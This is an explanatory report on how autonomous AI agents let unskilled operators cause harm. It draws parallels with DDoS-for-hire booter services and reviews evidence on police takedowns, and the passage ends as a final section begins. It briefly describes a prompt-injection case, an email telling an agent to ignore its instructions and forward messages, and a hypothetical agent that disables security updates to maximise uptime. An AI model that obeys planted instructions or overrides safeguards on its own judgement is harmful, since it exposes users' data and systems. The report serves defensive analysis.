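# Low-Skill Operators and Autonomous AI Agents: Risks and Safeguards

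## Agents, permissions and the two ways an unskilled operator causes harm

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it carries out the steps of a task itself instead of only answering questions about it. Agents can run commands, send messages, spend money and delete files. The operator is the person who sets up an agent, gives it access and tells it what to do. A low-skill operator, or novice, could not do the task unaided and cannot judge whether the agent's steps are safe.

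Software that substitutes for skill is older than AI. Booters, for example, are paid websites that flood a chosen target with traffic for customers who don't need to know how the flooding works. An agent can do a much wider range of tasks. The same one can tidy a mailbox and edit a payroll file for an operator who understands neither job. The operator can cause harm deliberately, or by giving the agent too much access or missing a mistake. Safeguards against malice often do little about mistakes, and vice versa.

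### What an agent consists of

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the agent has finished or needs an answer from a person. A chatbot stops after each reply so that a person can decide what to do with it, whereas an agent uses the result of each step in the next, and the operator may not look until the end.

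Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a mailbox on its own. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself. For example, the model writes a request to search for all messages from one sender, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. Tools are the services and applications that the harness can call, such as email, a calendar or a command line. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and systems the agent can reach. An agent on a company laptop can usually reach more files and systems than an agent on a private phone.

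Most tools also require an account, so an agent needs stored credentials. Agents identify themselves to services with secret keys or tokens, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. A token is a string of characters that works much like a password. The operator typically approves access once, and the harness then presents the token with every request, so the same approval still covers what the agent does days later. A thief who copies the token gets the same access, and the agencies warn that theft is easier when organisations never change their tokens, share them among agents or protect them badly.

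### One task, from instruction to deletion

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* cites "organize my inbox" as an example of a goal that people give to OpenClaw, an open-source agent they run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. The operator has named no steps, so the model has to supply them. It might list the last 500 messages, group them by sender, create labels for bills and family, archive old conversations and delete whatever looks like advertising. After each step, the harness returns the result and the model picks the next step.

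How much harm an unskilled operator can cause depends on the agent's permissions, meaning what it is technically able to do with files, commands, accounts, payments and networks. Google offers several levels of permission to programs that connect to Gmail, and the user approves the requested ones at installation. At one level, a program can read messages and settings but change nothing. A broader level, called "modify", lets it read, write and send mail, but not bypass the trash folder to delete messages immediately and permanently. Full access allows this too. Google tells developers to request full access only if their program needs to delete messages this way, since narrower levels cover everything else.

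Suppose the agent mistakes a batch of tax receipts for advertising. With read-only access, the worst it can do is make a bad suggestion. With the modify level, the receipts go to the trash, where the operator can still recover them if they notice in time. With full access, the agent can permanently delete them at once. The instruction and the mistake are the same in each case, and only the permission differs. According to the Australian guidance, an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

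Choosing a narrow permission level helps, but each level bundles several permissions together. The modify level, which an agent needs to tidy an inbox, also lets it send email. An operator who wanted a clean inbox therefore has an agent that can write to everyone in the address book. An expert would notice this and might block sending in the harness. A novice sees the consent screen halfway through a job they want finished and has little basis for refusing.

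Much therefore depends on the defaults, the settings that apply if the operator changes nothing. Someone who does not know that a setting exists will not change it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes cautious defaults for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex starts with network access off, and on the operator's own computer it works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, typically confining Codex to the current project folder. Separate rules determine when Codex must show an approval prompt, a request that the operator allow or refuse one action. Approval prompts depend on the operator's judgement, but the sandbox protects even an operator who cannot judge which actions are safe, as long as they leave it on.

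OpenClaw is at the permissive end of the range. According to Trend Micro, users can grant it any permission without an enforced security check, and it doesn't have to ask for approval before individual actions. The company considers it unsuitable for casual use.

### Malice without skill, and access without judgement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. An individual operator can cause harm through either of the first two.

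An agent supplies the skill that a malicious operator lacks, including which steps to take, which commands to type and how to respond to error messages. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), which concerns large-scale harm, defines a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A teenager who wants to knock a school's website offline has a smaller aim and much less money, but also lacks relevant experience. The victim is someone else, and the operator has a strong motive to get around safeguards by rewording a request, opening another account or switching to a different model.

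The operator who means no harm is often the victim, along with an employer, relatives or customers. This person gives the agent too much access or cannot tell that a step is wrong. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. A novice would see that the system stays up and miss the security risk that an experienced administrator would recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people have less opportunity to step in because agents act on their own before anyone has looked.

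In both cases the agent gives the operator the ability to do the work but not the ability to check it. This is probably less of a problem for the attacker, because anyone can see whether a website is offline, while the owner of the mailbox may not notice that the tax receipts are missing until the following spring.

Outsiders can also misuse a careless operator's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will process. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply. Searching the inbox doesn't require permission to send email, and an agent that could only read the mailbox and had no other tools could not forward anything.

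Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", because a trusted program uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The outsider is malicious and may be skilled, but can only do what the operator's permissions allow. Restricting those permissions therefore limits the damage from both honest mistakes and takeovers.

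### A model of expected harm

A short formula makes it easier to compare safeguards that work in different places:

**expected harm = number of operators × attempts per operator × chance of success × damage per success**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly economic damage from these four factors. The same factors apply to accidents if each ordinary task counts as an attempt and each error that nobody catches in time counts as a success.

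Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 would-be attackers each make ten attempts a year, for a total of 10,000. Without an agent, 2% of the attempts succeed, which gives 200 successful attacks. With an agent, 20% succeed, which gives 2,000. If the company that supplies the agent blocks half of the attempts, the number of successful attacks falls to 1,000. If the targets also keep good backups, so that each successful attack does a tenth of the damage, the total harm equals that of 100 attacks without backups. That is half the harm of the 200 unaided attacks, even though an attempt that gets past the block is still ten times as likely to succeed as an unaided one.

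The same arithmetic applies to the mailbox, again with invented figures. Suppose 1% of 10,000 tidying jobs end in the loss of something important, so 100 people lose mail. If deleted messages stay in the trash and nine in ten of those people recover them, ten people lose mail permanently. A more capable agent raises the attacker's chance of success and should lower the rate of honest errors, although people may respond to a more reliable agent by giving it riskier work.

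Clymer and colleagues refine the chance of success by making it depend on time. Their estimate of risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p(t)* the chance that an attempt succeeds after the novice has invested time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of how much time novices are willing to invest. A safeguard enters as delay. If a novice needs ten days of work with an unprotected model, and safeguards add twenty days of hunting for ways round them, the novice reaches on day thirty the chance of success that they would otherwise have had on day ten. Anyone who gives up sooner never gets there. On this account a safeguard that determined people can beat may still prevent much of the harm, provided that most novices are not very determined.

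*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm per attack, and adds a term for how widely a developer releases its system. Its lowest tier covers low-skill, high-volume attackers, who can cause substantial harm even with a low success rate if they make enough attempts.

### Where the multiplication misleads

The formula treats its factors as independent, but a change in one can affect the others. Murray and colleagues note that a better chance of success may attract more attackers. In the invented example, suppose that the agent's tenfold improvement also doubles the number of people who try. Attempts rise to 20,000 and successes to 4,000. Safeguards that work as designed, blocking half the attacks and cutting the damage from the rest to a tenth, then leave the equivalent of 200 attacks. That is the same as before agents,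 because the additional attackers offset the reduction the safeguards would otherwise have achieved.

Blocked people also try again. If everyone blocked in the original 10,000 tries once more, and the block again stops half, 7,500 attempts get past it instead of 5,000, and successes rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that attempts are independent. One published jailbreak, a method for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, can help many novices at once.

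An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A total of 100 could represent a hundred small losses or one disaster, and Murray and colleagues warn that rare catastrophic attacks can make up a substantial part of expected damage. The formula is more reliable for identifying where a safeguard acts and what might offset it than for calculating total harm.

The table below lists the main safeguards, subject to the caution above. A classifier here means a separate automated model that labels a request or an action as allowed or not.

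| Safeguard | Against an operator who means harm | For an operator who means none |
|---|---|---|
| Age and identity checks | Fewer operators; fewer returns after a ban | Fewer operators |
| Account bans | Fewer attempts per operator | Little effect |
| Refusals and classifiers | Lower chance of success | Fewer harmful errors, if they recognise the danger |
| Approval prompts | Little effect, since the operator wants the action | Fewer errors, if the operator can judge the action |
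| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Little effect where the operator controls them | Less damage per error or takeover |
| Backups and repaired weaknesses | Lower chance of success and less damage at the target | Less damage per error |

Control over the settings explains most of the difference between the columns. A careless operator benefits from a sandbox without having to think about it. An attacker who runs an agent on their own machine can switch the sandbox off and grant every permission available, so limits have to come from the provider (the company that supplies the model or agent) or the target's own defences. The provider can do less if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its files, because its safeguards are easier to remove and nobody can recall it after release.

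## How packaged attack tools changed who attacked whom online

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the few people who attacked computers were fairly skilled, mostly built their own tools, and often did serious damage, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how the criminal underground is adopting AI. The early web brought in many more people, who ran programs that others had written and had little idea how they worked. Experienced hackers called these newcomers "script kiddies", or "skids". Many of the programs were hard to use, so a side business in customer support developed, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the software themselves and rent it out as a service.

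Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, describe the resulting population as a set of rings. A very small core finds weaknesses in software and works out how to use them. A slightly larger group packages and sells what the core has made, and a large group of script kiddies runs the packages. People in the outermost ring, which is larger still, buy services that require no technical skill.

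### From downloaded programs to rented services

Protesters associated with the Anonymous movement used a program called the Low Orbit Ion Cannon to flood a website with traffic from their own computers. This is a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a site or connection until legitimate users cannot get through. The program's author had to know how to generate the traffic, but the protesters could run it without that knowledge. They needed a target and, because a single home computer achieves little, many other people to join in.

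Exploit kits did a harder job. They packaged exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of weaknesses in software, for people who could not write their own. Only the maker had to understand the weaknesses, but buyers still had to find an honest seller on forums full of scammers, pay an often high price, get the kit working and turn whatever they stole into money.

Zeus, malicious software for stealing from online bank accounts, was sold first as a product and later as a service. From 2007 its sellers charged several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers did not have to write the software, but they had to adapt it to a particular bank's website and get it onto victims' computers. Then the source code leaked, which destroyed the market for copies. People who understood Zeus started charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for customers who lacked that knowledge.

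The code for Mirai, which builds a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled by one person), also became public when its author posted it on a popular hacking forum in September 2016. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, says the author apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Anyone who downloaded the code could skip the programming, but still had to set up a control server, take over enough devices and keep control of them. One member of a criminal chat channel had managed this and then "got bored n deleted it".

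Ransomware, which locks victims out of their data until they pay, also moved to a rental model. The group behind LockBit let affiliates use its software for an entry fee of thousands of dollars. Affiliates no longer had to write ransomware, but they still had to build attacks with it, get it into an organisation's network and negotiate with the victim. Other criminals, however, specialise in selling access to networks they have already broken into.

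### What a booter customer buys

Booters, which are attack-for-hire websites, required less work from the customer than any of these tools. The name comes from "booting" an opponent out of an online game. Operators prefer the term "stresser", which suggests a stress test of the customer's own servers.

For around $20, a customer could launch as many ten-minute attacks as they liked for a month, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on a security research blog. Such attacks were enough to take down a home connection, a high school or a poorly defended business website. *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) found a median entry price of $4 across 62 sites in 2014. Customers who paid more could launch longer attacks and run more of them at once.

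*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) describes how customers use a booter. A customer finds one through a search engine or a forum, opens an account, pays, and enters the target in a web form. The website passes the order to an attack server that the operator has rented. In the most common type of attack, this server sends small requests to badly configured computers elsewhere on the internet, with the victim's address forged as the sender. Those computers then send the victim replies that are often 10 to 20 times as large as the requests.

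The customer sees only the form, but the operator has to keep lists of usable third-party computers, find hosting companies that tolerate forged traffic, replace payment accounts when PayPal closes them, and answer questions from customers who cannot use the website. The largest booters run dozens of servers.

### Who bought attacks, and against whom

Customers were largely gamers and other young people. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical uses: knocking opponents out of online games and disrupting school exams. Law enforcement agencies believe that most users are minors. Adults with grievances were customers too, including an electronics technician in New Mexico who attacked businesses that had fired or refused to rehire him.

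In data from three booters, Karami and colleagues found that the targets were mostly home connections and gaming servers, with a small number of government, media and police sites. In *Who Gets the Boot?* (2016), Noroozian, Korczynski and colleagues measured attacks independently, using decoy machines that record attackers' requests. Most attacks targeted ordinary users of internet providers, fewer targeted hosting companies, and fewer still targeted corporate networks.

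Few customers took precautions to hide their identity. After police seized a group of booter websites in 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues logged later visits to them. About 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, over 60% of transactions on cryptocurrency laundering services go through anonymous channels.

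The sellers were young as well. Hutchings and Clayton invited the operators of every booter they could find to take a survey and received 13 responses. Of the ten who described themselves, nine were aged 16 to 24 and eight were students. Some had started as customers. One wrote that part of the market was "kids who want to feel like they are hackers".

### Teenagers with other people's tools

One chain of cases links a teenage programmer to a teenage customer. A British boy wrote a booter called Titanium Stresser when he was 15. He launched 594 attacks himself, and his customers reportedly used the service for 1.7 million more. A court sentenced him to 24 months, which an appeal reduced to 21.

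*More Amazon than Mafia* (Musotto and Wall, 2020) recounts how a group called Lizard Squad then developed Titanium Stresser further for its own purposes. At Christmas 2014 the group disrupted Sony's PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox networks, and it later described the attacks as advertising for its new booter, LizardStresser. Police in the United States and the Netherlands eventually arrested two 19-year-olds on suspicion of running the service. They would have been 17 or 18 when it opened. The American pleaded guilty, served a three-month sentence and had to pay $350,000 in restitution.

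British police arrested six people who had bought attacks from LizardStresser. A 17-year-old among those prosecuted pleaded guilty to one denial-of-service attack and another offence, and had to pay the victim a little over £1,000. This sum and the supplier's measure different things, but the gap makes sense if a supplier is held responsible for thousands of attacks and a customer for a few.

Official figures on schools suggest that many young offenders need no attack tool. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), analysed 215 reports of data breaches caused by insiders in education between January 2022 and August 2024. Students caused 57% of them, according to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025). Stolen login details accounted for 30% of the incidents, and students were responsible for nearly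 all of those, often after guessing a weak password or finding one written on paper. Only 5% of the incidents involved sophisticated techniques. The sample contains only insider breaches, so it doesn't measure students' share of all attacks on schools.

Two of the ICO's cases show that the tools added little. Three pupils aged 15 or 16 used password-breaking tools from the internet to get into a system with information on more than 1,400 students. Another student, using only a staff login, viewed, changed or deleted the records of more than 9,000 people.

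### Did easier tools multiply the harm?

The records of several booters show that attacks were spread unevenly among the people who had these easy tools, and that damage did not grow in step with the number of users.

Musotto and Wall studied StressSquadZ, their name for a booter that operated for about six months before police closed it. Of its 1,451 members, 285 (about 20%) bought a plan and 127 (9%) appear to have launched an attack. The attack figure comes from the booter's forum, which the researchers could not match to the payment records, so it may miss customers who never posted. About half of the 359 payments were for a $1.99 trial, which could do little more than temporarily slow another gamer's connection.

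Karami and colleagues had data on three larger services. Two of them came from leaked databases and the third, VDO, published its own figures.

| Booter | Period | Registered users | Paying customers | Attacks | Main payment methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | 18 months | 26,075 | 3,963 (15%) | 483,373 | PayPal |
| VDO | 8 weeks | 11,975 | 2,779 (23%) | 138,010 | PayPal and Bitcoin |
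| LizardStresser | 2 weeks | 12,935 | 176 (1%) | 15,998 | Bitcoin only |

The low share of paying customers at LizardStresser suggests that a small obstacle can stop many casual attackers. Of its 225 support requests, 42 were from people asking to pay by PayPal. Press coverage probably also attracted visitors who were only curious, so the payment method may not fully explain the low share.

Paying customers attacked often. There were about 92 attacks per paying customer across the three services, which earned roughly 14 cents per attack. Customers with an unlimited subscription paid nothing extra for another attack.

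Musotto and Wall judged that most of these attacks had very low impact, and Vu and colleagues note that booters often cannot bring down major sites. In the formula for expected harm, booters greatly increased the number of operators and the attempts per operator, but the damage per success was far below that of the early expert attacks. The total harm could still be considerable. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that one service, vDOS, launched 915,000 attacks in two years. Those attacks lasted a combined 48 years, an average of about 28 minutes each.

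Counts of attacks do not show whether total damage rose, because a lost game counts the same as an outage at Netflix. A few attacks did far more harm than the rest. *Following the Money Hobbled vDOS Attack-for-Hire Service* (Krebs on Security, 2017) describes an attack, allegedly bought in revenge, that took the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for three days after he reported on vDOS. Within hours of his first story, police had arrested two 18-year-olds for allegedly running the service.

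Ransomware does much more damage per success, but renting it did not make every affiliate successful. Britain's National Crime Agency identified 194 LockBit affiliates, of whom 148 built attacks and 119 negotiated with victims, according to its *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Up to 114 of the 194 never received a ransom, though they may still have caused damage.

### Suppliers remained the bottleneck

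Attacks were concentrated among a few suppliers. On one Monday in December 2022, Light Blue Touchpaper counted 108 working booter websites, but only 20 reported more than 1,000 attacks a day. The largest reported 23,166 and the twentieth 1,446. Some of the others were scams that took money and delivered nothing.

Many small booters were also reselling the capacity of larger ones. Vu and colleagues saw automated orders from other services still arriving at the seized websites, and ten suppliers accounted for 97% of these sessions. The seizures targeted the biggest booters, so this figure may overstate concentration across the whole market, but it is consistent with operators' own accounts. One told Collier and colleagues that "70% of my power comes from other sites".

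The scarce skill in running a booter was mostly maintenance. Several operators reused leaked website code, but it was harder to find someone who would keep the servers running and move them each time a hosting company closed the account. According to *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, there was a distinct shortage of competent people willing to do this, and a booter that lost one could quickly lose its customers. A former operator described quitting after almost a year because the work "wasn't challenging enough at all".

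This qualifies the idea that packaging spreads skill. Booter customers rented the ability to attack from someone who had to keep the service running, and they lost it when that person was arrested or gave up. Nobody can take back leaked code, but the people who downloaded Zeus or Mirai had to maintain it themselves.

### Where an agent resembles a booter, and where it does not

Commercial AI agents, like booters, are usually hosted services. The customer opens an account, pays and says what they want, and the supplier runs the software. The supplier can therefore keep records, refuse an order or close the account. Dependence on a few suppliers made booters vulnerable to police action, and a novice who uses a company's hosted agent depends on that company in a similar way. An open-weight model removes this dependence, much as leaked code did, if the operator can get it running.

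Booters and agents differ most in ease of use. A booter offers one kind of attack through a form with a few fields, and the customer cannot get much wrong. An agent is general-purpose, so its operator has to describe the task and recognise whether the result is any good. This may explain why Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. They also found that newcomers valued the company and status of a hacking community, which a chatbot doesn't supply, as much as the knowledge. Their data run to the end of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

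An agent can also adapt to its target by reading the error message when an attempt fails and trying something else. A booter sends the same sort of traffic to every target, so a protection company can learn to filter it, and a customer whose attack fails can only try again or buy a bigger plan. Hughes and colleagues point out that defenders often detect mass attacks by their repeated patterns, and that AI-generated material varies much more.

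Booters charged a flat fee, so each extra attack was free, which encouraged customers to repeat attacks. An agent generally costs more to run the more work it does, so a long series of failed attempts uses up money or a usage allowance. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware mostly avoids this limit.

Perceived legality also differs between booters and AI agents. Using a booter against someone else's system is a crime in most countries, yet Vu and colleagues report that many users believed otherwise. The word "stresser" encouraged that belief, as did terms of service that made customers promise to test only their own networks. Five of the operators surveyed by Hutchings and Clayton thought that running such a service was legal where they lived. An AI agent, by contrast, is a lawful product, and most of what people do with it is harmless. Police therefore cannot treat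 its customer list as a list of suspects, and a teenager who asks it to get into a classmate's account may see no clear difference between that request and asking for help with homework.

AI agents might affect the suppliers of attack services most. Collier and colleagues found that booter operators had generally not automated their tedious server work because they lacked the technical skill. An agent might be able to do some of that work. If agents did take over the maintenance, attack services would depend less on the few people willing to do it. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person could run, but they found little sign of it in practice.

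## What reduced attacks by casual users of attack services

Since 2015, police have tried to reduce booter attacks by arresting suppliers and customers, seizing websites, visiting young people at home, buying search adverts and running fake booters. Researchers can count booter attacks from outside, so they can check whether these measures worked. The most detailed evidence comes from *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) and Vu and colleagues' 2025 study of later takedowns. In both, attacks fell after large operations against suppliers but recovered within weeks or months.

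### Two ways of counting attacks

Collier and colleagues used two datasets. The first came from decoy machines that resemble the badly configured computers booters use to reflect traffic at a victim. Each decoy logged the time and the victim's address when a booter tried to use it, but did not pass the attack on. The records cover five years from 2014. They include only reflected attacks, which appeared to make up over 70% of the attacks in the logs of three prominent booters. Coverage also varied by method. For a large booter called Webstresser, the decoys caught 97% of the attacks that used three common methods, but only about a third of all its likely reflected attacks.

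The second dataset came from the attack counters on booters' websites, which researchers had recorded weekly since November 2017. It covers at least 75% of active booters. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and one had started its counter at 150,000. The researchers excluded a booter whose figures were regularly multiples of 1,000 and found no sign of invented numbers among the ten most active. The two datasets correlate only moderately (0.47), but the large drops mostly appear in both at the same time.

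### Separating an intervention from the trend

Attacks were growing by about 1% a week and rose and fell with school holidays, so a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. The researchers instead used negative binomial regression, a method for modelling counts that vary more from week to week than independent random events would. Leaving out a small adjustment for Easter, the model is

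$$\ln(\text{expected attacks in week } t) = c + 0.010\,t + m(t) + \sum_k \beta_k D_k(t)$$

where *c* is a constant, *m(t)* adjusts for the month, and *D<sub>k</sub>(t)* is 1 while intervention *k* is thought to be having an effect and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β<sub>k</sub>* gives the size of the effect. For the FBI's operation in December 2018 it is −0.393. Since e<sup>−0.393</sup> is about 0.68, attacks ran about 32% below the number that the trend and season predicted.

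The model covers June 2016 to April 2019 and contains five statistically significant drops.

| Event at the start of the drop | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser arrests and takedown | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
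| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Multiplying the size of each drop in attacks by its duration gives a rough total of the attacks prevented. The closure on HackForums, a large hacking forum, prevented about four weeks' worth, the FBI operation a little over three weeks' worth, and the Webstresser takedown four or five days' worth.

To make these estimates, the researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction, then found an event that fitted each one. Their timeline has more than a dozen candidate events, so a match could be a coincidence, and they acknowledge that unknown factors may be responsible for the drops.

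Another problem is that each of the three Christmases in the modelled period falls inside one of the five drops, so the model had no ordinary Christmas for comparison. A holiday lull could account for much of the three-week fall after the vDOS sentencing, but it does not explain the fall that lasted from December 2018 until late February well. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same FBI operation using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found a reduction, but only a temporary one, and one booter was soon back at a new address.

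### Arrests and sentences did little on their own

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, re-examined the same events and interviewed police and nine booter providers. They counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on attacks. The other two were the Webstresser case and the FBI operation, which both also took websites offline.

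According to the 2021 paper, the Webstresser arrests reduced attacks for two weeks. Smaller booters had been reselling Webstresser's capacity, so attacks may have fallen because these sellers had nothing to sell, even if the arrests deterred no one. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the case.

Sentencing had no consistent effect either. Two of four sentencing events coincided with a fall in attacks, and longer sentences did not produce bigger falls. The 40% drop after the Mirai sentencing is the largest in the table, but Collier and colleagues suspect that big booters had shut down temporarily for other reasons. They found no discussion of sentences in the chat channels they studied. Providers told them they would avoid the mistakes that got others caught, and those outside the United States and Europe thought they were unlikely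 to be arrested.

After a phone call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. No one was arrested and nothing was seized. The booters could keep operating, but new customers had more trouble finding one that worked. Later attempts to build a replacement failed, and the trade scattered across small chat channels.

### Adverts aimed at people searching for a booter

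From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts targeting people aged 16 to 24 in Britain who searched for booters. The adverts, which psychologists helped design, warned that booter attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared the number of attacks on British and American targets, with each country's number set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. British growth resumed in August, about two months after the campaign ended. Because British attacks had stopped growing but hadn't fallen much, the researchers concluded that the adverts put off newcomers more than existing customers.

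The change is striking, but the adverts may not have caused all of it. There was only one campaign in one country, and it began within days of a British court sentencing a 19-year-old in the vDOS case. The NCA was also visiting young suspects at home, and from March 2018 it ran workshops for them. A comparison with the United States cannot separate the effect of the adverts from the effects of anything else that happened only in Britain.

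Later campaigns did not reproduce the earlier British result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven police campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using the same network of decoys. It compared the change in attacks in each country with the change in similar countries without a campaign. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the one in Portugal and rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that home visits, alone or combined with adverts, may explain the British result.

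But their method could miss a modest effect. The decoys record where the victim is, while the adverts reach customers in a particular country. In leaked data from one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets were ordered from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of the attacks ordered by Dutch customers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about a tenth, which is hard to detect in such noisy data. Adverts alone may have a small effect, but the evidence does not support relying on them.

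### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

The largest operation against booters began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters. The seizures took offline half of the booters operating at the time. In May 2023, police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped police identify the biggest services, then tracked how quickly the booters returned and whether their customers followed.

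| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40% for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

Most of the returning booters used nearly the same name as before, but their new addresses received 80 to 90% less traffic than the seized ones had. In the seized booters' Telegram channels, messages fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months.

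Attacks recovered anyway. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of booters' self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures. New small services made up the rest of the loss. In 2018, by contrast, the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third took about 60% of the market.

All four of the study's datasets show a significant fall after the first seizures. Two also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

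The reason the second round had so little effect is uncertain. It was much smaller, and nine of its 11 targets had already come back once. Operators who were willing to quit had probably done so after the first round, leaving the more determined ones.

The NCA also set up fake booters before the first seizures. Anyone who registered got a warning, and police visited a few of them in person. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest collapsed after roughly a week. The sites were mainly meant to make customers wonder whether the next booter they tried belonged to the police, and some forum users began warning each other about the fake sites.

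### Why customers gave up more easily than suppliers

Most customers were not committed to booting. Turnover was high, and many people lost interest after buying a few attacks. About 75% of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites went to only one of them, which suggests that many customers knew of no alternative. Many also gave up when paying became harder. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS by Brunt and colleagues, in which only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed the booter's accounts.

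Suppliers had software, subscribers and an income to protect. Some kept spare domains ready, and several offered customers extra days to make up for the interruption. By the second round, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site had fallen from eight hours to two.

Seizures affected suppliers mainly by making a dull job riskier. After the 2018 operation, several people who kept the servers running left the business. One told Collier and colleagues that the tedious work was no longer worth the risk. Of the 48 booters seized in 2022, 23 never returned, and two operators openly tried to leave the business by selling their code or seeking freelance programming work.

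The common belief that booting was legal also weakened. By 2023, Vu and colleagues found much less of it on HackForums. After the first seizures, most posts there about these attacks told others not to discuss them or said they were illegal. The researchers cannot tell which police action changed people's minds.

The customers who stayed away were probably casual users, while more committed customers found another service. This would explain why attacks recovered even though the returning booters lost most of their visitors, but the data do not track individuals between sites. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers, argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would still count as success.

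### Steering young offenders towards legal work

Since 2017, British police have referred young people at risk of committing computer crime to a national programme that explains the law and shows them legal ways to use their skills. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) searched police records for 1,041 people referred up to April 2025. Six (0.58%) had a proven computer misuse offence after referral, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven offence of any kind.

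The National Crime Agency compares the first figure with a rate of 1.14% for persistent computer offending among British teenagers. That rate comes from a survey in which teenagers reported their own behaviour, while the programme's figure includes only offences that police detected and proved. The survey rate also falls within the programme's margin of error, 0.3 to 1.3%. National reoffending rates of 26% for adults and 33% for juveniles are also a poor comparison, because the people referred to the programme may already have been less likely to offend. Follow-up ranged from a few months to nearly eight years. The agency acknowledges that it had no matched comparison group and makes no claim about cause.

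*An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who had attended the NCA's workshops and people who had received a police visit or a warning letter instead. The anonymous survey asked about past behaviour, so its results depend on respondents' memory and honesty. It had no comparison group of people whom police had not contacted. Neither evaluation measures reoffending well enough to show whether the programme works.

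### Analogies for AI agents

None of these studies tested AI agents, so what follows is a set of analogies that providers and researchers could check.

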